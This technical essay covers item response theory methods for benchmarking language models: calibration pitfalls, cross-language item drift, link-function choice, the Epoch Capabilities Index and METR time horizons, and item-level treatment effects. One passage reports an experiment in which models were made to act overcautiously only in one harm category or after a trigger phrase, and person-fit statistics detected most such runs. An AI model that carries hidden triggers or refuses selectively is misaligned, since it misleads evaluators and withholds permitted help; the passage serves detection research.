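Researchers can often obtain the probability that a language model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question, which is impossible with a human test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu's method uses these probabilities, as do Beta-IRT and the method in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. Takayama and Shimizu's method replaces the 1 or 0 in the likelihood with the probability of the right option, and can combine data from models that have these probabilities with data from models that have only right-or-wrong records.

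In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong records. Adding 50 models with answer probabilities made the estimates of the item parameters slightly more precise than adding 100 more models without them. But when they started with 100 models that had probabilities, adding right-or-wrong records at first made the estimates less precise, because the method gives noisy and precise observations equal weight. The benefit of the probabilities depends on how noisy they are, and the researchers chose that noise level instead of measuring it.

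They also applied the method to MMLU, using 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards. Twenty-two models had records of both right-or-wrong answers and probabilities, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher when based on the answers. Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring method. A model that gives the right option a 60% probability on every question scores 60% if its probabilities are averaged, but 100% if its most probable option is counted as its answer. When the researchers converted the probabilities to answers in this way, accuracy on the two leaderboards became much more similar. A developer who scored a model by its probabilities before an intervention and by its written answers afterwards could therefore find a gain even if the intervention did nothing.

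### Difficulty predicted from the question

Calibrating every new question on a pool of models takes a lot of computation. Truong and colleagues instead predict difficulty from the question's text, a method called amortized calibration. They used the language model Llama 3 8B to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, then trained a linear formula to predict difficulty from those numbers. Across 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties explained models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question. The formula is still fitted to the answers of a particular pool of models, so its predictions can reflect that pool's peculiarities.

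In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that item response parameters depend strongly on the models and benchmarks used to estimate them. They instead base difficulty on what each task demands, using a language model to rate 16,108 items on 18 rubrics. The rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as the amount of work a task takes. Each runs from level 0, for no demand, to level 5 and above. They estimate a model's ability on a rubric from how its success changes as the demand level rises. They tested 15 models, but an item's ratings would be the same if they had tested others.

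Rating each of an item's demands separately can distinguish causes of difficulty that a single b combines. For example, models will often fail an exercise that contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten are right. In an item response model, this exercise would have a high b. Under the rubrics, it has a high level for volume and a low one for quantitative reasoning, which makes it easier to see whether an intervention improved reasoning or just reduced slips.

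A rating reflects how demanding a task looks, but the task may be much easier or harder for models. A wrong answer key can make an easy question nearly impossible to get right without changing its rating. The step from level 1 to level 2 also may not equal the step from level 4 to level 5, so researchers can't convert a change in level into a number of logits. Ratings and difficulties estimated from models' answers are useful checks on each other, because an item that is much harder or easier for models than its rating suggests may have a faulty key or have leaked into training data.

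### Differential item functioning

An item can also be harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning. Translation is a common cause, since a phrase that is clear in one language may be ambiguous in another.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured this for two translated benchmarks. They tested 102 models on the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

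A whole benchmark may be harder in Swahili than in English because models are worse at Swahili, so the researchers had to separate this overall effect from changes in the difficulty of individual items. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and used them to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one. Then they tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English.

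Averaged over languages, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items shifted significantly in difficulty. The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. The tests left out the most stable quarter of items, which served as anchors. If none of the anchors shifted, the shares for the whole benchmarks are about 36% and 24%. Estimation error also inflates the average shifts, because with about 100 models, the difference between two difficulties can be estimated only to within a few tenths of a logit.

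Discrimination varied even more between languages than difficulty did. In the two-parameter model, agreement between the MGSM languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shifts of this size are as large as the effects of many interventions. If a developer tested a model in English before fine-tuning and in Swahili afterwards, translation alone would change the results on many items. Using the same Swahili items both times avoids most of this problem, because an item's difficulty cancels out of the change in logits. An intervention's item-specific effects are a kind of differential item functioning in which the groups are the untreated and treated versions of a model.

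### How calibration errors distort a measured effect

An item that no model in the pool solves has no finite best-fitting difficulty. Its estimated difficulty therefore depends on the prior, and all such items effectively get the same maximum value. Suppose two of them are estimated at 4, but their true difficulties are 4 and 8, and an intervention raises a model's ability to 5. The estimates predict that the model will solve each item 73% of the time. This is correct for the first item, but the model will solve the second only 5% of the time, so a general effect looks item-specific.

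Wrong item difficulties can also distort the estimated size of an ability shift. For example, a model's ability might rise from 3 to 5 logits on a test with 100 items of difficulty 0 and 100 unsolved items with a true difficulty of 6. If the item bank lists the unsolved items at 4, the estimated gain is only about 1.2 logits instead of 2.

This can happen even with a large pool if its models are too weak. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of MMLU's 270 high school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined. Repeated attempts help if models occasionally succeed. If they never do, the remedy is to recalibrate with stronger models as they appear, and until then to report results on unsolved items separately from the ability shift. Rated demands can still put these items in a rough order.

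Including treated models in the calibration pool can change the unit of measurement. Suppose the unit is the standard deviation of ability in the pool, and an intervention adds 2 units to every model. If the researcher adds all the treated versions to the pool and recalibrates, the standard deviation rises to 1.41 old units, so the same intervention adds only 1.41 new units. Including treated models can also make a narrow effect look general. If the intervention mainly teaches 20 particular items, those items sharply separate treated from untreated models. The fit may then give them a high discrimination, and therefore more weight in every treated model's ability estimate.

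The safeguard is to keep treated models and their close relatives out of calibration. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* did this for its six test models and excluded all models trained further after pretraining. When Balkır and colleagues held out a model, they removed it at every temperature setting (the degree of randomness in its output). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random, and 36 of the full set of 192 came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so close relatives probably ended up on both sides of the split. In their blog post of the same title (2026), they add that future models and new settings will need their own calibration.

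Leaked items can make a model's ability appear to increase. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 equally hard items correctly. If the answers to 40 of them leak into the fine-tuning data and the model's success rate on those items rises to 95%, its expected overall score rises to 59%. Its ability estimate under the Rasch model then increases by 0.36 logits, although nothing changed on the other 160 items. With a clean item bank, the leak is easy to see because the success rate on the leaked items is 36 points above the predicted 59%.

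Suppose 40% of the calibration models had trained on the same leaked answers. If they otherwise matched the tested model, the leaked items would look about 0.75 logits easier than they are, and the gap would shrink to 22 points. The estimated shift would hardly change, but the evidence against it would be weaker.

Researchers can guard against this by estimating the ability shift from items that no model could have seen, such as newly written ones, and then testing the older items for differential item functioning. Leaked items need calibrated replacements. To reduce this work, Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, the abilities of eight held-out models measured on the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with those measured on the original questions.

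Another check uses person-fit statistics, which measure how unlikely a model's pattern of answers is for its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible, but only in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. The statistics flagged 80% to 100% of these runs at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A leak should produce a similarly uneven pattern, though the researchers didn't test for leaks.

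Treating related models as independent makes difficulty estimates look more precise than they are. Balkır and colleagues ran 21 models at four temperature settings each, for a total of 84 configurations. If a model's errors on an item have a correlation of 0.9 between settings, the 84 configurations provide only as much information about the item's difficulty as about 23 independent models (84 / (1 + 3 × 0.9)). The usual standard error is then too small by a factor of 1.9. A test for item-specific effects that compares an item's difficulty between two such pools would give false positives for about 31% of unaffected items instead of 5%.

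Related models can bias the difficulties as well. If a third of the pool descends from one base model, questions that this model happens to answer correctly will look easy, and a model from another family will seem to have specific weaknesses on them. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their 6,544 entries are not independently developed model families, and that related models can violate the independence assumption behind their standard errors. Resampling whole families instead of single models can give more realistic standard errors. Leaving out one family at a time and recalibrating shows which difficulties depend on that family.

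## How far the ability scale depends on the chosen link

Better calibration can reduce these errors, but it can't show that a gain of one logit is the same amount of improvement for a weak model as for a strong one. Whether the two gains count as equal depends on the link function, which the researcher chooses before fitting the model.

### Stretching the scale

Let Pᵢ(θ) be the probability that a language model of ability θ solves item i. Take any strictly rising function G, define a new ability λ = G(θ), and redraw every item curve as

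Pᵢ*(λ) = Pᵢ(G⁻¹(λ))

where G⁻¹ undoes G. A language model that had ability θ now has ability G(θ), and its chance on item i is Pᵢ(G⁻¹(G(θ))), which is Pᵢ(θ) again. Every predicted probability stays the same, so no number of right and wrong answers can favor one scale over the other. The models also keep their order, because G is rising. Only the distances between them change.

For example, suppose the Rasch model fits perfectly and G is the exponential function. With β = exp(b), the item curve becomes

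P = λ / (λ + β).

The table shows an intervention that adds one logit to the ability of both a weak and a strong model.

| | Weak model before | Weak model after | Strong model before | Strong model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in logits (θ) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ability on the exponential scale (λ) | 1 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 54.6 |
| Success on an item with b = 0 | 50% | 73% | 95% | 98% |
| Success on an item with b = 2 | 12% | 27% | 73% | 88% |

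In logits, the intervention has the same effect on both models. On the exponential scale, it adds 1.7 to the weak model's ability and 34.5 to the strong model's, 20 times as much. Both scales give exactly the success rates in the last two rows. The exponential scale is also defensible, because doubling λ doubles the odds of success on every item, and someone could reasonably call that being twice as able.

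Whether an effect is general for one model doesn't depend on G. If a single shift from θ to θ + δ accounts for the model's gains on all items, then so does a single shift from G(θ) to G(θ + δ). The choice of G can matter when a researcher compares shifts that start at different abilities.

To determine distances on the ability scale, researchers have to assume something about either the abilities or the curves. In *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models*, Yinqiu He (2023) fixes the distribution of abilities and proves that any two sets of item curves that fit the answers converge as the test gets longer. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) instead takes the link as given and shows that, in the limit, the answers determine the distribution. Fixing the distribution makes more sense for a random sample of pupils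 than for a pool of language models, whose makeup depends on what developers happened to release.

Most work on language models fixes the form of the item response curves. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) shows, for international school tests, that when the curves are logistic, only a linear change of the ability scale leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Such a change multiplies every shift in ability by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between shifts. The size of a single shift still means little without its unit. *Causal inference for ordinal outcomes* (2015) gives two average effects on a latent scale that mean the same thing in observed outcomes, although one is five times as large as the other.

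### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that puts language models on one scale even if they have taken different benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They apply the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks, treating each one as if it were a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

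where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as in any two-parameter model, so they gave WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks made little difference, but an anchor fixes only the zero and unit. The relative sizes of the gaps between models come from the S-shaped curve.

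The researchers also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted about as well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. But the two curves can give different effect sizes. Suppose one intervention takes a model from 50% to 60% on a benchmark, and another takes a stronger model from 85% to 95%. These are equal gains in capability on the straight line, but on the S-shaped curve the second gain is about three times the first. The published comparison reports how well the curves fit, but not how much the choice between them changes the gaps between models.

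Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method but kept the logistic curve. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It treats scores as draws from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. The difficulties must sum to zero, and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1. A final linear conversion puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks.

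The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. An intervention that raises a score from 50% to 60% would therefore count as a gain of 5 index points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI.

In its FAQ on the index, Epoch AI describes the scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about need not be linear in index points. The model's fit to the data can't establish that equal rises are equally impressive. In an analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump was about 1.6 times the first, yet many people had found it less impressive. The researchers suggested that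 more frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had softened the impression, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Another possibility is that equal distances on the scale aren't equally impressive. For instance, if capability C is remeasured as 1 − exp(−C), the first jump becomes the larger one, and the benchmark curves, redrawn for the new scale, fit the data just as well.

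### Linear or exponential progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues compared these horizons with their own estimates and fitted the relation

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. Each additional unit of C multiplies the time horizon by 40, and each 0.19 units doubles it.

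The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, which looks like a steady climb on a chart of C. By the formula, their time horizons grew 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months, which looks like accelerating growth on a chart in minutes. The choice of scale also affects where a model falls between two others. For example, o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the capability scale but only 15% of the way in predicted time horizon.

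The formula is a version of the exponential stretch in the first table. METR's statistical model strengthens the connection because it is also logistic. In that model, the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the AI model's time horizon, which represents ability, minus the logarithm of the task's length, which represents difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore takes the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing it with the index.

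The same choice affects how large an intervention's effect appears. If a new training method raises C by 0.19 for two models with time horizons of 4 minutes and 3 hours, it doubles both horizons, adding 4 minutes to one and 3 hours to the other. The gains are equal in C, but in minutes the stronger model's gain is 45 times as large. Minutes may be the more useful scale for a company that wants to hand over longer jobs, but neither scale shows which model improved more in some deeper sense.

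### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that no current metric measures AI capability in equal units. If time horizon did, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Linear gains in ability would then produce exponential gains in time horizon.

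The index avoids that result, but its equal units come from the assumed curve. Lewis considers the choice between the logistic and a similar curve a fairly minor problem, and is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Under the logistic, a rise from 10% to 25% must represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 75% on every benchmark, whether it tests coding, geography or story writing.

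This assumption is doubtful even if every question follows the Rasch model. If half of a benchmark's items are very easy and half are very hard, its curve has a long flat stretch in the middle, where a logistic curve is steepest. The index uses only total scores, so it can't correct for such differences in shape. Another drawback of using totals, Ho and colleagues note, is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

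Requiring all items to share a curve shape doesn't always fix the scale, either. In the first example, the redrawn curves λ / (λ + β) also have one common shape, stretched by a different amount for each item. If the model allows each item its own slope, the same answers fit a shared-shape model on both the logit and the exponential scale, so the researcher has to specify which shape the items share to fix the scale.

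The curve's shape matters so much because designers build benchmarks around current models. A benchmark is most useful when it separates today's models from each other, so its difficulty and slope depend on the models it measures. Lewis imagines a case where progress is slowing while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Models would still climb from low to high scores at the usual pace, so progress would look steady. An item response model can detect the narrowing by estimating a steeper slope for each new benchmark, but only if it uses the right curve shape.

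Lewis applies this to an apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues had found that growth at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. The finding is tentative because their detection method gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models released at about the same time. The index may therefore have started to measure something slightly different, on which new models did especially well.

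Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but this may not confirm the acceleration, because both measures could share the same distortion. Lewis points out that METR's test joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones, and that the trend bends at about the point where models finish the first set. Lewis calls the evidence for this distortion far from conclusive, because the slopes could have risen for other reasons and the fit could have adjusted for them correctly.

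If the curves don't have to share a shape, the remaining assumption is that each one rises with ability. Mokken scaling, which assumes nothing about the curves' exact form, can rank models but can't measure the distances between them. A researcher could then erase the 2024 acceleration by stretching the part of the scale below the April 2024 frontier until growth was equal before and after that date. The redrawn curves would all bend at the same ability, which is hard to believe, but the scores alone couldn't rule them out.

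### Broad trends and particular gaps

Lewis accepts that the argument leaves the broad picture of progress largely intact. Replacing each model's index value with its rank gives a similar chart, and the ranks and index values correlate at about 0.97. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times with some benchmarks left out at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, although every refit used the same S-shaped curve.

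A trend can be robust to the choice of link even when comparisons between interventions are not. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 correlate with their squares at 0.97, yet on the squared scale the last step (from 81 to 100) is more than six times the first (from 1 to 4). Progress can therefore look almost the same on two scales, while an intervention appears to help strong models more on only one of them.

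Ranks also show why a scale can't depend on which models exist. In another of Lewis's examples, a laboratory has a much better model ready to release. The top rank rises by one if the laboratory releases that model at once, but by 100 if it reaches the same model through 100 small releases.

Data can sometimes help choose between curves. Chess organisations switched their ratings from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. Such evidence comes from the tails of the curves, but benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are usually too few and too noisy to provide it.

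### A test for equal units

Additive conjoint measurement, a theory Luce and Tukey published in 1964, offers a way to compare distances without choosing a link. It takes two factors that jointly produce an outcome, here the language model and the item, and uses a change in one to measure changes in the other.

In the first table, the treated weak model solves the item with b = 2 in 27% of attempts, and the untreated weak model does exactly as well on an item with b = 1. For the strong model, both rates are 88%. In both models, the intervention offsets the switch from the item with b = 1 to the item with b = 2. A researcher can observe this from success rates alone, without knowing that the curves are logistic.

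For this to define a unit, different pairs of items must give consistent results. Under the conditions Stanford AIMS Lab sets out, models must keep the same order on every item, and items must keep the same order for every model. The table of success rates must also pass double cancellation, the test applied earlier to interventions and model sizes. If the table meets these conditions and the models and items are varied enough, there is a scale on which ability and difficulty add. That scale is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

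Items with different slopes can fail. The success rates below come from a two-parameter model in which the three language models are spaced one unit apart in ability.

| | Item 1 (a = 1) | Item 2 (a = 1) | Item 3 (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 18% | 44% | 50% |
| Medium model | 38% | 68% | 88% |
| Strong model | 62% | 85% | 98% |

The weak model does better on item 2 than the medium model does on item 1 (44% against 38%), and the medium model does better on item 3 than the strong model does on item 2 (88% against 85%). If ability and easiness added up on some scale, the weak model would therefore do better on item 3 than the strong model does on item 1. But the weak model gets 50% on item 3 and the strong model gets 62% on item 1, so no link function can make this table additive.

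Researchers can rarely run this test on people, but they can run it on language models by repeating each question. Putting both comparisons in the example two standard errors apart takes about 1,100 attempts per model and item. Stanford AIMS Lab also describes a test that uses the whole table at once, fitting one rising curve of unknown shape that is shifted sideways for each item. If this curve fits well where the Rasch model didn't, only the logistic shape was wrong. If a model with a separate slope for each item still fits clearly better, the items don't share a unit.

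Passing the test supports a conclusion only about the models and items tested, and even noise can pass if a researcher deletes enough of the items that don't fit. Psychologists also dispute whether a theory about exact orderings carries over to probabilities. The choice between adding and multiplying also remains a convention. On the exponential scale, the intervention multiplies both models' λ by 2.72, and a change of item likewise multiplies β. The test can show that the intervention has the same effect on both models as a given change of item, but the logit scale is the one on which the two effects are equal only because, by convention, effects are measured as differences.

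### The Rasch school

Followers of Georg Rasch regard equal slopes as a requirement of measurement. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch methods to language models, describes the principle that the data should fit the model rather than the other way around. On this view, the remedy for unequal slopes is to change the items.

Wright (1988), in *How Interaction Denies Objectivity*, explains the objection by comparing two textbooks. If boys learn more from one and girls more from the other, nobody can conclude which is better without specifying the pupils. Wright argues that slope and guessing parameters build interactions like this into a test and so make objective conclusions about either people or items impossible.

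Wright's objection to unequal slopes is only partly right. In a two-parameter model with positive slopes, a stronger language model has a higher chance of answering each item correctly, so the order of the language models doesn't depend on the items. The order of the items can depend on the language model, because curves with different slopes cross. The gap between two language models, measured in log odds, also depends on the item's slope. The objection therefore applies to claims about how much an intervention helped, but not to claims that it helped.

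The Rasch model is strict, but under it, total scores are enough to estimate ability. Stanford AIMS Lab presents a proof that, among additive models, only the logistic curve has this property. Anyone who reports plain accuracy as a full summary of ability implicitly assumes the Rasch model.

Other psychometricians reply that items do differ in slope, and that discarding those that don't fit a common slope wastes information. Requiring equal slopes would remove many items from the safety benchmarks calibrated by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, where slopes varied roughly tenfold, and the Epoch index would have to drop either WeirdML or ARC-AGI. Losing those items would not be worthwhile for ranking models, but a smaller set with parallel curves is useful for comparing an intervention's effects on weak and strong models, because that comparison depends directly on the scale's unit.

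Lewis adds that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the log odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and that the relationship between those log odds and general capability could still be nonlinear. This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI's effects on the world. It matters less for a claim that fine-tuning raised the odds of success on a defined set of tasks, which is enough for many studies of interventions.

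### What an intervention study can conclude

If one ability drives success and no item curve falls as ability rises, these conclusions hold under any rising link:

- The intervention raised or lowered a given model's ability.
- One intervention left a given model with more ability than another did.
- A small model with the intervention matches or beats a larger one without it. A claim that the intervention is worth a tripling of training compute for a given model also holds, because two models with equal ability on one scale are equal on all of them.
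- The intervention hurts small models and helps large ones.
- One model gained more than another, if the smaller rise lies entirely within the larger one on the ability scale.
- The effect on one model is general, if its new success rates match those expected of an untreated model with higher ability.

These conclusions need a particular link, or evidence that the items share a unit:

- The intervention adds the same amount of ability to weak and strong models, or twice as much to one as to the other.
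- The intervention works better on larger models, when it helps both and neither rise lies within the other.
- A second round of training adds less ability than the first.
- One intervention has a larger average effect across models. Suppose A adds one logit to both models in the first table, and B adds three logits to the weak one only. B has the higher average in logits (1.5 against 1), and A has the higher average on the exponential scale (18.1 against 9.5).
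- The intervention produced a bigger jump than an ordinary year of progress, when the two start from different abilities.
- The intervention will add as much ability to the next, stronger model as it did to this one.

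## Separating general effects from item-specific effects

Researchers can draw most of these conclusions from benchmark scores, but they need results on individual items to tell whether an effect is general. Medical and educational researchers have the same problem, because a treatment can affect some symptoms, or scores on some test questions, more than others. The statistical model they use to deal with this also works for language models.

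### A common effect plus item deviations

An explanatory item response model adds known facts about the test-takers or items to ability and difficulty. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix (2023), in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With the Explanatory Item Response Model*, used it to let an intervention's effect vary from item to item. For item i, the model is

logit(P) = θ − bᵢ + T(δ + uᵢ)

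where T is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. θ is ability without the intervention, and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. The common effect, δ, is the ability shift for the average item. The deviation, uᵢ, is whatever the intervention adds or removes on item i beyond that. If δ = 0.8 and uᵢ = −0.3, the intervention adds 0.5 logits on the item.

The model treats the deviations as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, every item shifts by the same amount, δ. With δ = 0.8 and τ = 0.2, about 95% of items gain between 0.4 and 1.2 logits. If τ is 0.8 instead, the range is −0.8 to 2.4, and the intervention makes success less likely on 16% of items.

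When the same model attempts the same item with and without the intervention, the difference in logits is

(θ − bᵢ + δ + uᵢ) − (θ − bᵢ) = δ + uᵢ.

Difficulty cancels out, so the researcher doesn't have to calibrate the item, and errors in an item bank can't distort the result. If the effect is common to all items, easy and hard items show the same change.

Item difficulty cancels even with one attempt per version. If every uᵢ is zero, the probability of getting an item right only with the intervention is exp(δ) times the probability of getting it right only without it, whatever the item's difficulty. If 60 items go from wrong to right and 20 go from right to wrong, the estimated shift is ln 3, or 1.10 logits, with a standard error of 0.26. McNemar's test uses the same two counts.

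The formula assumes that all items have the same discrimination. If discriminations differ, even a general shift produces unequal gains in logits (aᵢδ on item i), so a τ above zero is evidence of item-specific effects only once the researcher has ruled out differing discriminations as the cause.

### Antidepressants, symptom by symptom

*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applied the model to 24 randomised trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. The data were ratings of 5,313 patients after six weeks on an SSRI or a placebo, using the 17 items of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which include low mood, guilt, insomnia and weight loss. Each item has three or five ordered levels, so the model predicts the odds of a higher level instead of a correct answer. Here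 θ is the severity of depression, so a negative effect is an improvement.

The first analysis used total scores, as is usual. SSRIs lowered the total by 0.26 standard deviations, and the effect didn't vary significantly with how depressed patients had been at the start. The item-level results are less consistent with a uniform drug effect than the total scores are.

| Model | Average effect (logits) | Standard error | Standard deviation of item effects (τ) |
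|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect on every item | −0.22 | 0.027 | fixed at 0 |
| Effect varies between items | −0.20 | 0.052 | 0.18 |

The effects vary between items by nearly as much as the average effect. For a similar symptom that isn't on the scale, Gilbert and colleagues predict an effect between −0.58 and 0.17. If item effects are normally distributed, SSRIs would worsen about one in seven such symptoms.

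The standard error nearly doubles because the 17 items are a sample of the symptoms that a depression scale could include. The average of 17 deviations has a standard error of τ/√17, or about 0.045, and combining this with the original 0.027 gives 0.052. Gilbert and colleagues compare the loss of precision to having a quarter as many patients. But recruiting more patients would reduce only the 0.027 component, so the standard error could not fall below about 0.045 without more items.

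Someone who cares only about these 17 items can use the smaller figure. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) explains that the constant-effect model estimates the effect on the items used, while the varying-effect model also accounts for the choice of items. The same distinction applies to benchmarks, where a developer may want to know about the particular questions or about the skill they sample.

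Six of the 17 items form a subscale that psychiatrists designed to measure depression severity more purely. The effect was −0.38 on these six and −0.11 on the other eleven, and this split explained half of the variance in item effects. A trial of the same drug in the same patients would therefore find an effect almost twice as large if it used only the six items instead of all 17.

Side effects may be part of the reason, since SSRIs can cause insomnia, loss of appetite and sexual problems, and the scale has items for all three. A drug could relieve depression while making these ratings worse, which would be an item-specific effect. But the model gave all items equal discrimination, and the six core items may respond more strongly to depression. If their discrimination were 3.4 times that of the others, a general effect alone would produce the same split.

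VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, derive a way to check, for continuous outcomes, whether a treatment affects the items only through the latent variable. If it does, the treatment's effect on each item divided by the strength of that item's dependence on the latent variable must be the same for every item.

The antidepressant analysis also left out the 36% of participants who had no ratings at six weeks. Some of them had quit because of side effects or because the treatment wasn't working, so the remaining SSRI and placebo patients may no longer be comparable. This matters less for a language model, which can't drop out, but excluding runs that crash or time out can cause the same bias.

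Effects are also uneven in fields other than psychiatry. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) found variation hidden behind average effects in data from economics, education and health in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*. In one of 15 education trials that Ahmed and colleagues analysed, a single test item accounted for 40% of the overall effect.

### When item effects look like differences between test-takers

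Total scores can also make an item-specific effect look as if it depends on ability. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, and an intervention adds one logit for every model on the easy items and nothing on the hard ones.

| | Weak model (θ = −2) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 50% to 73% | 98% to 99% |
| Hard items | 2%, no change | 50%, no change |
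| Accuracy gain on the whole benchmark | 11.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Shift in Rasch ability estimated from the total | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The intervention seems to help only the weak model, and this time converting the total to an ability estimate doesn't correct this. The weak model's total depends mostly on the easy items, where the intervention works, while the strong model's total depends mostly on the hard ones. On each item, the intervention has the same effect in logits on both models.

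Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues show in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that summary scores alone can't distinguish an effect that depends on item difficulty from one that depends on a person's ability. They found an example in a randomised trial of a second-grade reading programme. The programme's effect seemed to vary with pupils' earlier test scores, but the item-level data showed that this was because the effect differed between easier and harder items. Claims that a technique works only in larger language models need the same item-level check, particularly if the technique helps more at some difficulty levels than at others.

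### The case against parametric models

The explanatory model above lets the effect vary between items but gives every test-taker the same average shift. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, argue that item response models can fail when the shift differs between test-takers. They simulated an experiment with five outcome measures, each with 13 levels. When the treatment raised every subject's latent score by exactly 2, an item response model gave the right answer. When the effect varied between subjects, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimates were substantially biased.

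The model they tested assumes that latent scores vary equally in the treated and untreated groups, and it sets that variance to 1. In the second simulation, the treated group's variance is 2. If the fitted unit were based on the average variance of 1.5, the effect of 2 would be estimated as about 1.6. Some of the bias may therefore come from an error in the unit, and estimating a separate variance for each group could reduce it. Still, a researcher with only a few measures might not notice the error.

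Fu and Green recommend avoiding item curves altogether. They sum many items into an index, build several such indices, and assume that each one is a straight-line function of the latent outcome η plus noise:

Yⱼ = λⱼη + noise

Setting λ₁ = 1 makes the first index the unit of measurement. The researcher can estimate the other λs from the treatment's relative effects on the indices or from the correlations between them. Dividing each index by its λ puts them all in the same unit. The researcher then averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and compares the treated and untreated groups. This method allows effects to vary freely between subjects.

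The method's main assumption can also be tested. If the treatment acts only through η, its effect on index j must be λⱼ times its effect on the first index. Fu and Green checked this in an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in which canvassers talked with voters about immigration. Among 1,578 respondents, the full conversation moved an index of attitudes by 0.42 and an index of policy views by 0.69. The ratio is 1.65, close to the estimated λ of 1.55, and a formal test did not reject a single latent outcome. But both effects had standard errors of more than a quarter of their size, so the test could easily have missed a modest departure from proportionality.

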